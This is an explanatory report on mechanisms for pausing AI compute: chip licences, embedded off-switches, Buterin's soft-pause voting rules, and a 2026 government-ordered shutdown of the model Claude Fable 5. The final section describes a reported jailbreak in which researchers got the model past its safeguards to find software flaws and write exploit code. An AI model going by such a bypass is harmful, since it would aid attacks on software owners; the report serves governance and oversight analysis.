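If a machine runs for an average of *R* years between halts and each halt lasts an average of *H* years, it is idle for a fraction *H*/(*R* + *H*) of the time. If a reactor runs for ten years between halts, stops of 71 days would leave it idle about 2 percent of the time. Stops as long as Tomari 3's, which will be nearly 15 years if it returns in early 2027, would leave it idle about 60 percent of the time. An AI pause scheme that rarely causes unwanted stops could still lose a lot of computing time if restarting is slow.

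AI chips would lose more of their value than reactors in a halt of that length, because newer chips would soon outperform them. A chip that lost 30 percent of its value every year would be worth about half its original price after two idle years and less than 1 percent after 14. The loss would be slower if a pause also stopped companies from making better chips. A reactor can still be useful after 14 idle years, and since 2023 Japanese law has allowed reactors to operate for more than 60 years, so an owner may be able to make up some of the lost time.

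Japan's power companies could recover some of their costs through higher prices, but an AI company with no working chips would have little to sell. Data-centre owners would therefore have even more reason than power companies to press for a quick restart. In the bargaining model, their larger losses would also let a holdout demand more in exchange for consent.

Those who order a halt could make it less likely to drag on by setting the conditions for restarting in advance, an issue that also arose with Claude Fable 5 in 2026. They could also give the halt an end date, after which the machines would restart unless enough holders voted to keep them off, but the machines might then restart while the danger remained.

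## Chips that stop when a licence runs out

Japan's reactors stayed off because their owners obeyed the government. An AI chip with an offline licence would automatically shut down or slow down when the licence ran out, wherever it was and whoever owned it.

### How an offline licence works

The licence relies on a pair of cryptographic keys. The issuer signs each permit with a private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't forge one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* sets out the parts of such a system, which would work as follows:

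1. The manufacturer stores the issuer's public key in the chip, in memory that nobody can change, together with a number that identifies the chip.
2. The issuer signs a permit that states the chip's number, the permit's own serial number and the amount of use it allows.
3. The operator loads the permit into the chip.
4. The chip checks the signature and its own number. It also checks that the permit is newer than the last one it used, so that the operator can't use a permit twice.
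5. A meter in the chip counts down the allowance.
6. When the allowance runs out, the chip shuts down or slows until the operator loads another permit.

Intel already sells something similar for commercial reasons. Its On Demand service requires customers to buy a licence before they can use certain functions of a chip they own.

The chip never has to be online, because an operator can carry permits into the data centre on a storage device. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that the issuer could approve renewals automatically in normal times and refuse them in special cases, for example if someone had moved a chip to a prohibited country. Automatic approval would save a lot of work, but it would change the default. If the holders sent no instructions, the issuer's computers would keep sending permits, so the holders would have to order a pause.

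Chips that need a licence renewed stop when no renewal arrives, so their owner can't keep them running by blocking messages. A signal to switch off would be unreliable because, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) explains, the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block the signal.

The drawback is that a chip responds the same way to a refusal and a broken connection. Suppose each permit lasts seven days and the operator renews it daily. The chips then always have at least six days left, so they can keep running through a six-day network failure, but also for six days after the holders refuse to renew. Designers can't lengthen one period without lengthening the other.

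### Limits on operations and limits on time

Suppose a permit covers as many operations as a chip can perform in a week at full speed. A chip working at a quarter of its capacity would take four weeks to use it up. If renewal were refused, the busiest chips would stop first, which suits a pause aimed at large training runs. But a lightly used chip could hold an unused allowance for months, and an operator who expected a refusal could build up a reserve on spare chips.

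A time limit stops every chip on a known date, however much it has been used. A pause that has to begin everywhere at once, as Buterin's would, needs a time limit. The chip needs a clock that its owner can't set back and that keeps running when the power is off. A time limit also doesn't cap the amount of computation, so an operator with faster chips could do more before the deadline.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, proposed an early version of the licence. He favoured metering use by counting clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. At a billion ticks a second, a one-week allowance would be about 600 trillion ticks. Ticks are fairly easy to count and give a reasonable estimate of how much training a chip could have done. But the count stops when the chip is off, so it doesn't guarantee that the chip will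 stop by a given date. A chip could have both a tick limit and a date limit, and stop at whichever came first.

Meters could also track energy use or the data that chips send one another. A limit on that data would leave small jobs alone and mainly affect jobs spread over many chips, such as training a large model. It would also affect some services for ordinary users that run across several chips.

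### Where to put the lock

The quickest method would be to change the firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip's basic functions. Petrie estimated that existing chips could support offline licences within a year if they had three fairly common features: a check that rejects firmware the manufacturer has not signed, a block on going back to an older version, and secure memory that keeps its contents without power. Al Ramiah and colleagues rate this kind of lock as easy to introduce but weak against tampering.

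#### Embedded off-switches

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes a stronger lock made of thousands of small "security blocks" spread across the chip. Each block controls a simple but essential function, such as adding numbers or routing data, and has its own allowance. To renew the allowance, the block generates a random number, which the operator passes to the issuer. The issuer returns a signed permit that is valid only for that number. Every operation reduces the allowance by one, and the function stops when the allowance reaches zero.

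Despite its name, an embedded off-switch makes a chip need permission to continue running. To use the chip without a licence, someone would have to defeat most of the switch's blocks without damaging the circuits next to them.

A block needs about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100 AI chip. Ansari (2026) reviews 20 proposed mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and doubts that 40,000 transistors would be enough once designers had added protection against sophisticated attacks. But blocks twice as large would still use only 1 percent of the chip's transistors, so space is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

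Issuing the permits would be a bigger job. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two permits per block per day. That comes to two billion permits a day, or about 23,000 a second. No official could check each one, so the holders would have to approve a general instruction and let computers sign the permits.

A power cut could also cause an unwanted stop. The allowance returns to zero whenever the chip is switched on, so the chip needs permission to start as well as to continue. Petrie recommends licences that last for days so that chips can keep working through a network failure, but this would not help a chip that restarted during the failure. If a storm cut off both power and communications, the chips would stay idle after the power returned until the operator found another way to exchange messages with the issuer, such as a satellite link.

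Losing the signing keys would be far worse. If an attacker destroyed every copy, the chips would never work again, so Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places.

#### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues would put most of the control in a second processor, the guarantee processor, which sits between the AI chip and the outside world. A tamper-resistant enclosure surrounds the chip and the guarantee processor. They call the combination a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG.

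The guarantee processor has access to the instructions and data that go in and out of the AI chip, so it can enforce more detailed rules than a simple meter can, such as a limit on the total computation used to train one model. It could also require a firmware update, say every three months, and block the chip if none arrived. Whoever signed the updates would then control the chip's permission to continue, even without a separate operating licence.

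If the enclosure detected tampering, it would erase the secret keys inside and could also disable the AI chip permanently, much as active protection systems do in some nuclear weapons. This response would be kept separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

Ansari thinks one enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but notes that it creates a single point of failure. Sending all the chip's data through another processor might also slow the chip down, and nobody has published a measurement of how much.

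### Approving a run and renewing a fleet

Sastry and colleagues were discussing the approval of risky training runs when they compared shared control of AI chips with PALs. Petrie and colleagues describe a similar control for flexHEGs, in which chips would carry out certain runs only if one or more authorities had signed for that particular run. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements. Four include approval before training, three include offline licences, and only one includes both.

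The comparison with PALs works fairly well for a new run, because refusing permission leaves things as they were. The developer loses time and money, but the holders can take weeks to decide without interrupting anyone's service.

There is also a technical reason to withhold consent at the start. Running a trained model takes much less computing power than training it. Sastry and colleagues warn that someone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can therefore skip the most expensive step. Weights, unlike warheads, are easy to copy, and refusing to renew the original chips' licences won't stop copies running on chips outside the scheme.

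Renewing the licences of a whole fleet of chips is much less like using a PAL. Refusing to renew them stops models that people already rely on, including harmless ones, and the pressure to sign the renewal grows the longer the chips are off.

Even for new runs, a PAL has an easier task because it only has to recognise a code. A chip that requires approval for a training run also has to recognise the run, which a developer could describe as something else or split into smaller jobs. In the flexHEG design, each chip would attach a "receipt" to its results showing how much computation had gone into them, and the next chip would add its own share. The guarantee processors could then block any step that would take the total over a limit.

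With a fleet licence, the chip counts all work the same way and needs none of this, so the arrangement that most resembles a PAL is the harder of the two to build.

### What happens at expiry

Suppose one data centre serves three customers: a hospital that uses AI to help read scans, a bank that uses it to check card payments for fraud, and a developer training a new model. They have no other supplier, and the licence for the chips they use has just run out. What happens next depends on what the designers programmed the chips to do when a licence expires.

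| At expiry | Hospital | Bank | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full shutdown | Doctors have to read every scan unaided | Has to accept, refuse or delay payments without the check | Loses any work since the last saved copy |
| 1 percent of normal speed | A two-second reading takes more than three minutes | Results come too late for a customer at a till | A month of training would take more than eight years |
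| Grace period | Has time to call in staff or find another service | Has time to switch to simpler checks | Can continue training until the period ends |
| Saving work first | Service still stops | Service still stops | Keeps nearly all its progress |
| Basic permitted work only | Keeps its service if its model is approved | Keeps its service if its model is approved | Has to stop |

A full shutdown is the simplest option to enforce, but an embedded off-switch might not stop the whole chip at once. Each block counts its own operations, so some could run out of allowance before others, and the chip might produce wrong results before it failed completely. In a hospital, a wrong reading would be more dangerous than no reading. To prevent this, designers would need to stop the whole chip while every block still had some allowance left.

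The reduced speed in the table comes from a RAND Corporation proposal that Ansari describes. At 1 percent of normal speed, 100,000 chips could do about as much work as 1,000 chips at full speed. That might be enough for the hospital if the operator gave it priority, although each answer would be slow. Without a rule about priority, the operator might give the remaining capacity to whoever paid most.

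A chip with a seven-day licence and a three-day grace period stops after ten days without renewal, just as it would with a ten-day licence. With the grace period, though, the operator and its customers know after seven days that the renewal is late and can prepare. Grace periods help most if missed renewals are usually due to faults, and do most harm if a dangerous model could cause damage within the three extra days. Issuers could get a similar effect by spreading the chips' expiry dates evenly over a week. If renewal were refused, about a seventh of the chips would stop each day, and the operator could move urgent work, such as a hospital's, to those still running.

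Letting a developer save its work before the chips stop mainly helps the developer, whose run may be the reason for the pause. The benefit would often be small, since developers usually save copies of a model during training. If they saved one every hour, a sudden halt would lose half an hour of work on average, or 5,000 chip-hours for a run on 10,000 chips. A guaranteed chance to save could also help a developer move the model to chips without a lock.

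Petrie and colleagues propose the last option, which they compare to a "bill of rights" for chip owners. Chips with an expired licence could still work in groups too small to be dangerous, or run models that the authorities had approved in advance. Most chips that serve the public might then never need a licence, and only developers would apply for one.

This would make a fleet licence much more like permission to start a new run. A refusal would stop development while the hospital and the bank carried on. A holdout would also have less bargaining power, because the operator would keep most of its income during a halt.

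But the permitted work could not easily be changed later, since an owner could decline to install an update. A mistake in the rules might therefore be permanent. An approved model might also turn out to be dangerous after years of use, and refusing to renew licences would not stop it.

### How ready the technology is

Ansari rates each mechanism as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. None of a chip lock's main functions is in the first two categories if the lock has to withstand a determined attacker.

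| Function | Ansari's rating | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Counting operations | Requires R&D | The H100 has counters, but they are for debugging and firmware can reach them |
| Off-switches and licences enforced by hardware | Requires R&D | Chips with the lock built in, and proof that it resists tampering |
| FlexHEGs | Requires R&D | A guarantee processor and enclosure that governments would trust |
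| Approval of a run by several parties | Speculative | A prototype, and a rule for when one party does not respond |

Today's chips have some of the parts needed for this. The H100 checks that its firmware has a valid signature, and it holds cryptographic keys that the manufacturer fused into it. Nvidia designed these features for cloud services that many customers share, and they do not protect the chip from physical attack.

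Another gap Ansari lists is that Nvidia's protected mode did not cover jobs spread over many chips. Ansari relies here on an April 2025 account by Petrie and colleagues, who mentioned that Nvidia had suggested adding the function to its next generation of chips, so the gap may since have narrowed or closed.

Petrie's estimate that firmware licences could be ready within a year doesn't necessarily contradict these ratings. A firmware lock might be good enough for a company that wants to stay on good terms with its supplier, while a treaty between rival governments would need a lock that a state could not secretly defeat. Ansari argues that even a treaty lock would not have to be perfect. It should make cheating more expensive than complying for companies and criminal groups, and leave evidence if a government tampers with its own chips. Altering thousands of chips one by one would be impractical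 for governments, so the greater danger is a hidden flaw introduced during design or manufacture.

Controls on whole data centres are further along than controls built into chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates the readiness of data-centre controls "high", meaning that no technological obstacle remains, and that of chip controls "low", because they had no working prototypes. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect that cutting the power to a monitored facility would work as a last resort. However, their review covers only technical feasibility, and Colgan and colleagues found that American officials could not lawfully cut the power quickly. For now, a government that wanted a halt would have to rely mainly on stop orders.

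Chip locks would also take years to develop and deploy. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. If the leading chip companies started in late 2026, the locks would become widespread sometime between 2032 and 2034.

Until then, refusing to renew a licence would stop newer chips but not older ones, which would give operators a reason to keep their old hardware. Some of it would also be hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of the world's about 20 million advanced AI chips have no known owner.

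## Three signatures a week: the soft pause proposal

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed the soft pause in a few paragraphs of *d/acc* in January 2025. He preferred to make people legally liable for the harm their AI systems cause, and would turn to the pause only if convinced that the world needed something more "muscular".

### What the proposal says

Buterin wanted the ability to cut the world's available compute by about 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical time. The scheme has three rules:

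1. The lock goes into newly made industrial-scale AI hardware. Consumer devices stay outside the scheme.
2. The hardware keeps running only if it receives signatures from three major international bodies every week. All three must sign, and at least one must have no military affiliation.
3. The signatures work on every device, so the holders have no practical way to keep one running without the rest.

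An ordinary offline licence is tied to a particular chip. Under the third rule, a permit would in effect be tied only to the week, so anyone with that week's signatures could use them on any locked machine. The holders might still cheat during a pause by passing signatures privately to a favoured army. Buterin mentions that the hardware could optionally guard against this by requiring proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together. Everyone could then use the signatures.

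The proposal doesn't name the three bodies or explain who would appoint their officials or what evidence would justify a refusal. It also allows two of the three to have military ties.

The lock could not deliver the planned cut for some years, because it would go only into new hardware. If the world's AI compute doubled every year and every new industrial chip had the lock, older chips would still supply 12.5 percent of the total after three years and about 6 percent after four. Refusing to sign would therefore not remove 90 percent of compute until the fourth year.

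### Why Buterin chose hardware

One reason was that he distrusted rules based on the cost of training. A failed Californian bill, SB-1047, had covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a leading model that had cost only $6 million. Buterin thought compute was a more reliable target because AI quality had depended heavily on it over several generations. But the DeepSeek example also counts against his proposal, because if developers can do much more with the same chips, the 1 to 10 percent that remain during a pause become more dangerous.

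He also wanted the proposal to cover armed forces, which he considered the most likely source of a catastrophe with superintelligent AI. Governments usually exempt their own militaries from safety laws. An exemption would be harder to arrange if the limit were built into the hardware and inspectors checked machines at random. A government could still order unlocked chips from the factory, so the inspections would have to cover military sites.

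He thought export controls were based on trust in one's own side and distrust of the other. He preferred to limit everyone equally, and thought it risky for the United States to race ahead and then force terms on China. He also expected strong pressure against extending the lock to consumer hardware, because ordinary users would find it a nuisance to go online every week.

Buterin called both liability and the pause stopgaps. He wrote that in five years a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do now. A two-year pause would therefore take up much of the time in which a limit on industrial hardware could be effective. He wanted people to spend the pause working on defences against cyberattacks, engineered diseases and manipulation.

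Buterin has since become more favourable to slowing down before a crisis. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to building large data centres in December 2025, Buterin replied that it would be better to build the pause button, according to Asianet Newsable's *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*. *Crypto Bubble Check* (Frances, 2026) reported that by November 2026 he thought slower growth in compute "seems quite net good". He argued that better algorithms would let today's data centres do in four years what bigger ones could do in two, so the delay would do little harm.

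### How often the lock would fail

Buterin expected the lock to do developers little harm before a crisis, but that depends on how often the chips would stop by accident. Suppose each body fails to sign one week in 1,000, or about once in 19 years, and the failures are independent. If all three bodies must sign each week, the probability that every signature arrives in all 52 weeks of a year is 0.999¹⁵⁶, or 0.855, so the chance of at least one unwanted stop is 14.5 percent.

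Under a 2-of-3 rule, two bodies have to fail in the same week. The chance of that in any given week is about 3 × 0.001², or three in a million, which is about 0.016 percent a year.

Now suppose that a real danger appears, and each holder has a 0.6 chance of recognising it and refusing to sign. Under 3 of 3, the chips keep running only if all three holders miss the danger, which has a probability of 0.4³, or 0.064. They stop 93.6 percent of the time. Under 2 of 3, at least two holders have to refuse:

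3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.648

The chips then stop only 64.8 percent of the time. Requiring 2 of 3 signatures instead of all 3 makes unwanted stops more than 900 times rarer, but missed stops five and a half times as common.

*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) studies this trade-off for committees that accept a project if enough members vote for it. Members sometimes misjudge projects, both good and bad. Requiring more votes makes the committee less likely to accept a bad project but more likely to reject a good one. In the soft pause, the "project" is another week of computing.

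They found that a simple majority is best when members make both errors equally often and a project picked at random would be worth nothing on average. If members almost never reject a good project, requiring more approvals can only help. The figures above are close to the second case, since each holder wrongly withholds a signature one week in 1,000 but would wrongly sign in 40 percent of dangerous weeks.

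Compared with the 2 of 3 rule, the 3 of 3 rule raises the chance of a halt by 0.3 percentage points in a safe week and 28.8 points in a dangerous one. If a danger arose once a century on average, 3 of 3 would be the better rule whenever a missed stop did more than about 54 times as much harm as an unwanted one. A catastrophe would easily do more harm than the loss of 54 weeks of computing. But Japan's experience suggests that a halt can last much longer than its cause. If every unwanted stop took a year to undo, 3 of 3 would be the better rule only if a missed stop did more harm than the loss of about 54 years of computing.

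### When holders fail together

All these figures assume that the three bodies act independently, but they might use the same software or network. If a common fault silenced all of them once in 10,000 weeks, the yearly chance of an unwanted stop under 2 of 3 would rise from 0.016 percent to about 0.5 percent. Under 3 of 3 it would barely change, from 14.5 to 14.9 percent. An attack on the holders could have the same effect as a common fault.

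The three bodies could also rely on the same safety report and always draw the same conclusion from it. They would then act as one holder, and either rule would stop the chips 60 percent of the time. To get the benefit of three signatures, each body would need its own access to AI companies and its own technical staff.

The voting rule may also change how the holders behave. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) argues that an organisation's structure influences the kinds of errors its members make. Under 3 of 3, a single refusal shuts down the world's AI data centres, while under 2 of 3 it has no effect without a second. Refusing is therefore much more frightening under 3 of 3. If that fear halved each holder's chance of refusing, from 0.6 to 0.3, the 3 of 3 rule would stop a real danger 65.7 percent of the time, hardly more often than 2 of 3 would with the chance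 still at 0.6.

### Signing out of habit

Even a well-judged refusal to sign will usually look like a costly mistake. Suppose an official believes there is a 5 percent chance of catastrophe in the coming week. Refusing could well be the right choice, but in 19 cases out of 20 nothing would have happened. In the twentieth, the halt would prevent the catastrophe that could have proved the official right. Signing attracts no attention, and if it turns out to be a mistake, two other bodies will have made the same one.

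Proper checks also take a lot of work. Three bodies signing every week would have to make 156 assessments a year between them, and nearly all would end in approval. An official who has found nothing wrong for five years has little reason to keep looking as hard.

The United States has decades of experience with a similar duty, the yearly renewal of national emergencies. Declaring an emergency gives the president extra powers, such as the power to block foreign property. Under the National Emergencies Act, as published by govinfo, the federal government's document service, an emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president has published a notice continuing it in the previous 90 days. Congress passed the Act in the 1970s to stop emergencies from continuing indefinitely.

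Most of these emergencies have continued anyway. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists 91 declarations up to June 2026. Presidents or Congress formally ended 33 of them, five appear to have lapsed because nobody renewed them, and about 50 are still in force. Together, those 50 have required roughly 600 annual renewals. Even among the five apparent lapses, the president had already lifted the restrictions under one emergency, and a new emergency had replaced another.

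The oldest emergency dates from November 1979, when Iranian students held American diplomats hostage in Tehran. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency, as Little (2025) recounts. A president can also renew several emergencies at once. On 12 January 2026, President Trump extended five with a single notice, according to AILA's *President Trump Issues Continuation of Multiple National Emergencies* (2026).

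Congress had added two other checks. It could end an emergency without the president's signature, and it was supposed to meet every six months to consider doing so. Democracy Journal's *Rebalancing National Security* calls all three safeguards "impotent". The Cato Institute puts much of the blame on a 1983 Supreme Court decision that undermined Congress's power to end emergencies. It argues that the Act, whose sponsors had been appalled in the 1970s to find four emergencies in force at once, ended up making emergency rule normal.

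This record shows that an expiry date alone does not make anyone reconsider. It is weaker evidence of how the holders of a soft pause would behave, because a president who lets an emergency lapse gives up his own powers. Many of the emergencies also support sanctions that presidents may have had good reasons to keep. An outside body would have less to lose by refusing to sign, although AI companies and governments would press it to do so.

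With an automatic lock, carelessness would at least have consequences. In 2018 another emergency concerning Iran technically lapsed because its renewal was two months late. The president then renewed it as usual, and it is still in force. Under the soft pause, chips would have been off for those two months. The officials responsible would therefore make sure the signature arrived on time, but the easiest way would be to have a computer send it.

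According to Srugim's *הקריאה למאסק וצוקרברג*, an Israeli news report, Buterin has since proposed "slowdown triggers", conditions that governments would agree on in advance and that could set off a temporary halt. These might help, since a holder who refused because a condition had been met could point to an agreed reason and would attract less personal blame. His examples include a global pandemic, a sharp rise in unemployment from automation and signs of losing control of the technology. Official figures would make a rise in unemployment fairly easy to check, but not whether automation caused it. Loss of control is the most important trigger for the soft pause and the one experts would be most likely to dispute.

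### Refusing for advantage

Sah and Stiglitz assume that committee members want the same thing and differ only in their judgement, but states want different things. Although Buterin's holders would be international bodies, states would fund them and choose their leaders, and a state that dominated one of these bodies could use that body's signature.

A state that is behind in AI might gain from a halt. Suppose the leading state has 80 units of compute, 2 of them on old chips without the lock, while a rival has 10 units, 3 of them unlocked. The leader normally has eight times as much compute, but during a halt it would have 2 units to the rival's 3. The rival's researchers could also use the halt to learn from what the leader had already published. In the bargaining model, a holder who gains from a halt can demand more in return for signing.

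Strategic refusals would also make honest ones less convincing. If a body had withheld its signature twice to win trade concessions, other governments would doubt its third refusal even if it had found a real danger. They would have to examine its evidence, which could be secret or come from a single company.

### All the chips or none

The all-or-none rule prevents a holder from using the lock to punish a particular country or company. China's veto of the UN force in Macedonia mainly hurt Macedonia. Under the soft pause, a state with a similar grievance could not switch off just one country's chips. It would also stop its allies' chips and its own, which should discourage refusals over minor quarrels.

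The rule also makes it easier for companies to accept a pause. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) points out that when one company holds back, its rivals can release better models and take its customers, so none wants to go first. If all their chips stop together, no company in the scheme loses ground to another.

However, the rule makes every refusal extremely expensive. Suppose the locked chips earn $10 billion a week and a suspicious training run is using 1 percent of them. Stopping that run alone would cost about $100 million a week. If the run could do $1 trillion of damage, stopping it would be worthwhile once the chance of that damage exceeded 0.01 percent. But the holders can only stop all the chips at once, which is worthwhile only if the chance exceeds 1 percent. They would reasonably sign despite many warnings that justified stopping one developer,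 so regulators would still need stop orders for individual companies. A lone holdout could also use the whole industry's losses as bargaining leverage.

### Changing the voting rule

The table compares Buterin's rule with three alternatives, again assuming that each holder independently fails to sign one week in 1,000. The last column shows what would happen if routine signing reduced each holder's chance of recognising a danger and refusing from 0.6 to 0.2.

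| Signatures needed to run | Unwanted stop within a year | Real danger stopped, careful holders | Real danger stopped, routine signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 14.5% | 93.6% | 48.8% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.016% | 64.8% | 10.4% |
| The non-military body and either of the others | 5.1% | 74.4% | 23.2% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 91.3% | 26.3% |

Under a 2-of-3 rule, two bodies with military ties could keep the chips running over the third's objections, so Buterin's requirement for a non-military body would lose most of its effect. Giving that body a veto, as in the third row, would fix this but also make it the obvious one to bribe or attack.

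A 2 of 3 rule would also make a long pause harder to sustain. Suppose two holders refuse to sign, and each has a 2 percent chance every week of giving in permanently. Under 2 of 3, the chips restart as soon as either gives in, so the pause has about a 12 percent chance of lasting a year. Under 3 of 3, both have to give in, which raises the chance to about 58 percent.

With careful holders, a 4 of 5 rule works surprisingly well. It stops a real danger almost as often as 3 of 3, causes far fewer unwanted stops, and doesn't let a lone holdout force one. This fits another of Sah and Stiglitz's results, that the best number of approvals rises as a committee grows, but by less than the number of members added. In principle, designers could keep adding holders until errors almost disappeared. *Fallibility in Human Organizations* (Sah, 1991) describes an engineering theorem that unreliable parts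 can make a completely reliable system, but notes that this requires infinitely many parts and therefore an infinite cost. Even two extra holders would give rival governments two more bodies to trust, each with its own experts and sources of evidence.

Designers could also keep the 3 of 3 rule but have the bodies sign one week ahead, or give the chips a one-week grace period. A body would then have to miss two deadlines in a row to cause an unwanted stop. If its failures in successive weeks were independent, the yearly chance of such a stop would fall from 14.5 percent to about 0.016 percent, the same as under 2 of 3, and any one body could still cause a stop by refusing to sign. But a cyberattack that blocks one signature may well block the next. If half of all failures lasted into a second week, the yearly chance would be about 7.5 percent.

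Either method delays a real pause by a week. Signing ahead is more flexible, because the bodies could issue a month of signatures in quiet times and return to one week if they became worried. But they could not withdraw signatures they had already published, and a sudden change to shorter permits might itself alarm governments and markets.

A pause by a single holder could also be set to expire. As Buterin describes the scheme, one holder could keep the chips off indefinitely, although he had only a year or two in mind. The chips could instead accept two signatures after four weeks without the third. One holder could still stop them at once, but would have to persuade a second within those four weeks to keep them off. A lone holdout could therefore threaten at most four weeks of losses, and the chips would still stay off if all three bodies stopped signing.

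The rule would need a limit on repeated use, because otherwise a holder could refuse for four weeks, sign for one, and then refuse for another four. But if each holder could refuse alone only once a year, a holder who did so over a false alarm in January could not stop the chips alone in June if there were a real danger.

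## The 2026 shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and other halts of running AI

In 2026 the US government and the AI company OpenAI each halted AI work that was already under way, though nobody has built a way to pause all the world's AI chips. The first halt came in June, when a government letter led Anthropic, another AI company, to switch off its new model Claude Fable 5 for every user. These halts stopped particular models or training runs and left the chips free for other work. Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout, so its customers lost much less than they would in a pause of all industrial chips.

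### The shutdown by date

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes the launch, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's own timeline.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic disables them for everyone within hours |
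| 26 June | The government lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and selected partners used it to defend software. Fable 5 has strong safeguards that block requests for help with hacking, among other things. Only those safeguards kept the public from using the model's more dangerous abilities, so a reported way to bypass them alarmed officials.

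### How a running service came to need consent

Until 12 June, Anthropic did not need anyone's permission to run Fable 5. At 5:21 that evening, Washington time, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required it, "until further notice", to apply for a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign person access to it, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter also threatened civil and criminal penalties.

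The letter ordered the existing service to stop and required permission to start it again. Because the order had no end date, the Commerce Department could have kept the models off for foreign users by not answering licence applications, much as a permanent member of the Security Council can keep open-ended sanctions in place.

Americans could legally still use both models. But "foreign person" included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Even a check that was right 99.9 percent of the time would have let through 1,000 of every million foreign users, and each could have counted as a violation. Anthropic therefore cut off all users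 and asked Amazon's cloud service, which also offered the models, to revoke access for "all users in all regions", LBC reported.

The officials involved may not have minded that an order about foreign nationals shut the model down worldwide. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused.

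Mythos 5 was easier to bring back in stages because its users were known organisations. On 26 June the government approved access for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Nobody could draw up a similar list for a model that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

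### Two accounts of the danger

According to Freifeld's report for Reuters, Lutnick warned in his letter of an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use or obtain the models. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details.

Sacks publicly gave more of the government's case. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein (2026), quotes him as saying that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

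Anthropic agreed that a bypass existed but thought it was minor. On 12 June it said the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. On 30 June it added that Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

Anthropic also tested other models, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders argued in an open letter that Fable 5 was not uniquely dangerous.

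The comparison is the best public evidence about the danger, and it favours Anthropic, because attackers could get the same ability elsewhere and removing Fable 5 did not deprive them of it. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a commercial interest in the result. The tests also covered only what Amazon's researchers had done. An attacker who got completely past the safeguards would have had the hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic said at the end of June that nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak that would allow this, though it expected someone eventually would.

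The government's actions are hard to reconcile with either version of the danger. If the government feared abilities that GPT-5.5 also had, restricting only Anthropic would achieve little, yet Rozenshtein writes that it reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. If it feared the full abilities of Mythos 5, it published no evidence that anyone had reached them through Fable 5. On the public evidence, the halt looks like an unwanted stop because the known danger did not justify it, though secret evidence could change that judgement.

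### What Anthropic agreed to

In the letter withdrawing the controls, which DW describes from a Reuters report, Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to:

1. detect and address security risks proactively;
2. cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
3. report any malicious activity to the government.

He added that the department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke these commitments. Mythos 5 remained restricted to approved US organisations.

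Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic publicly promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work towards a common industry standard.

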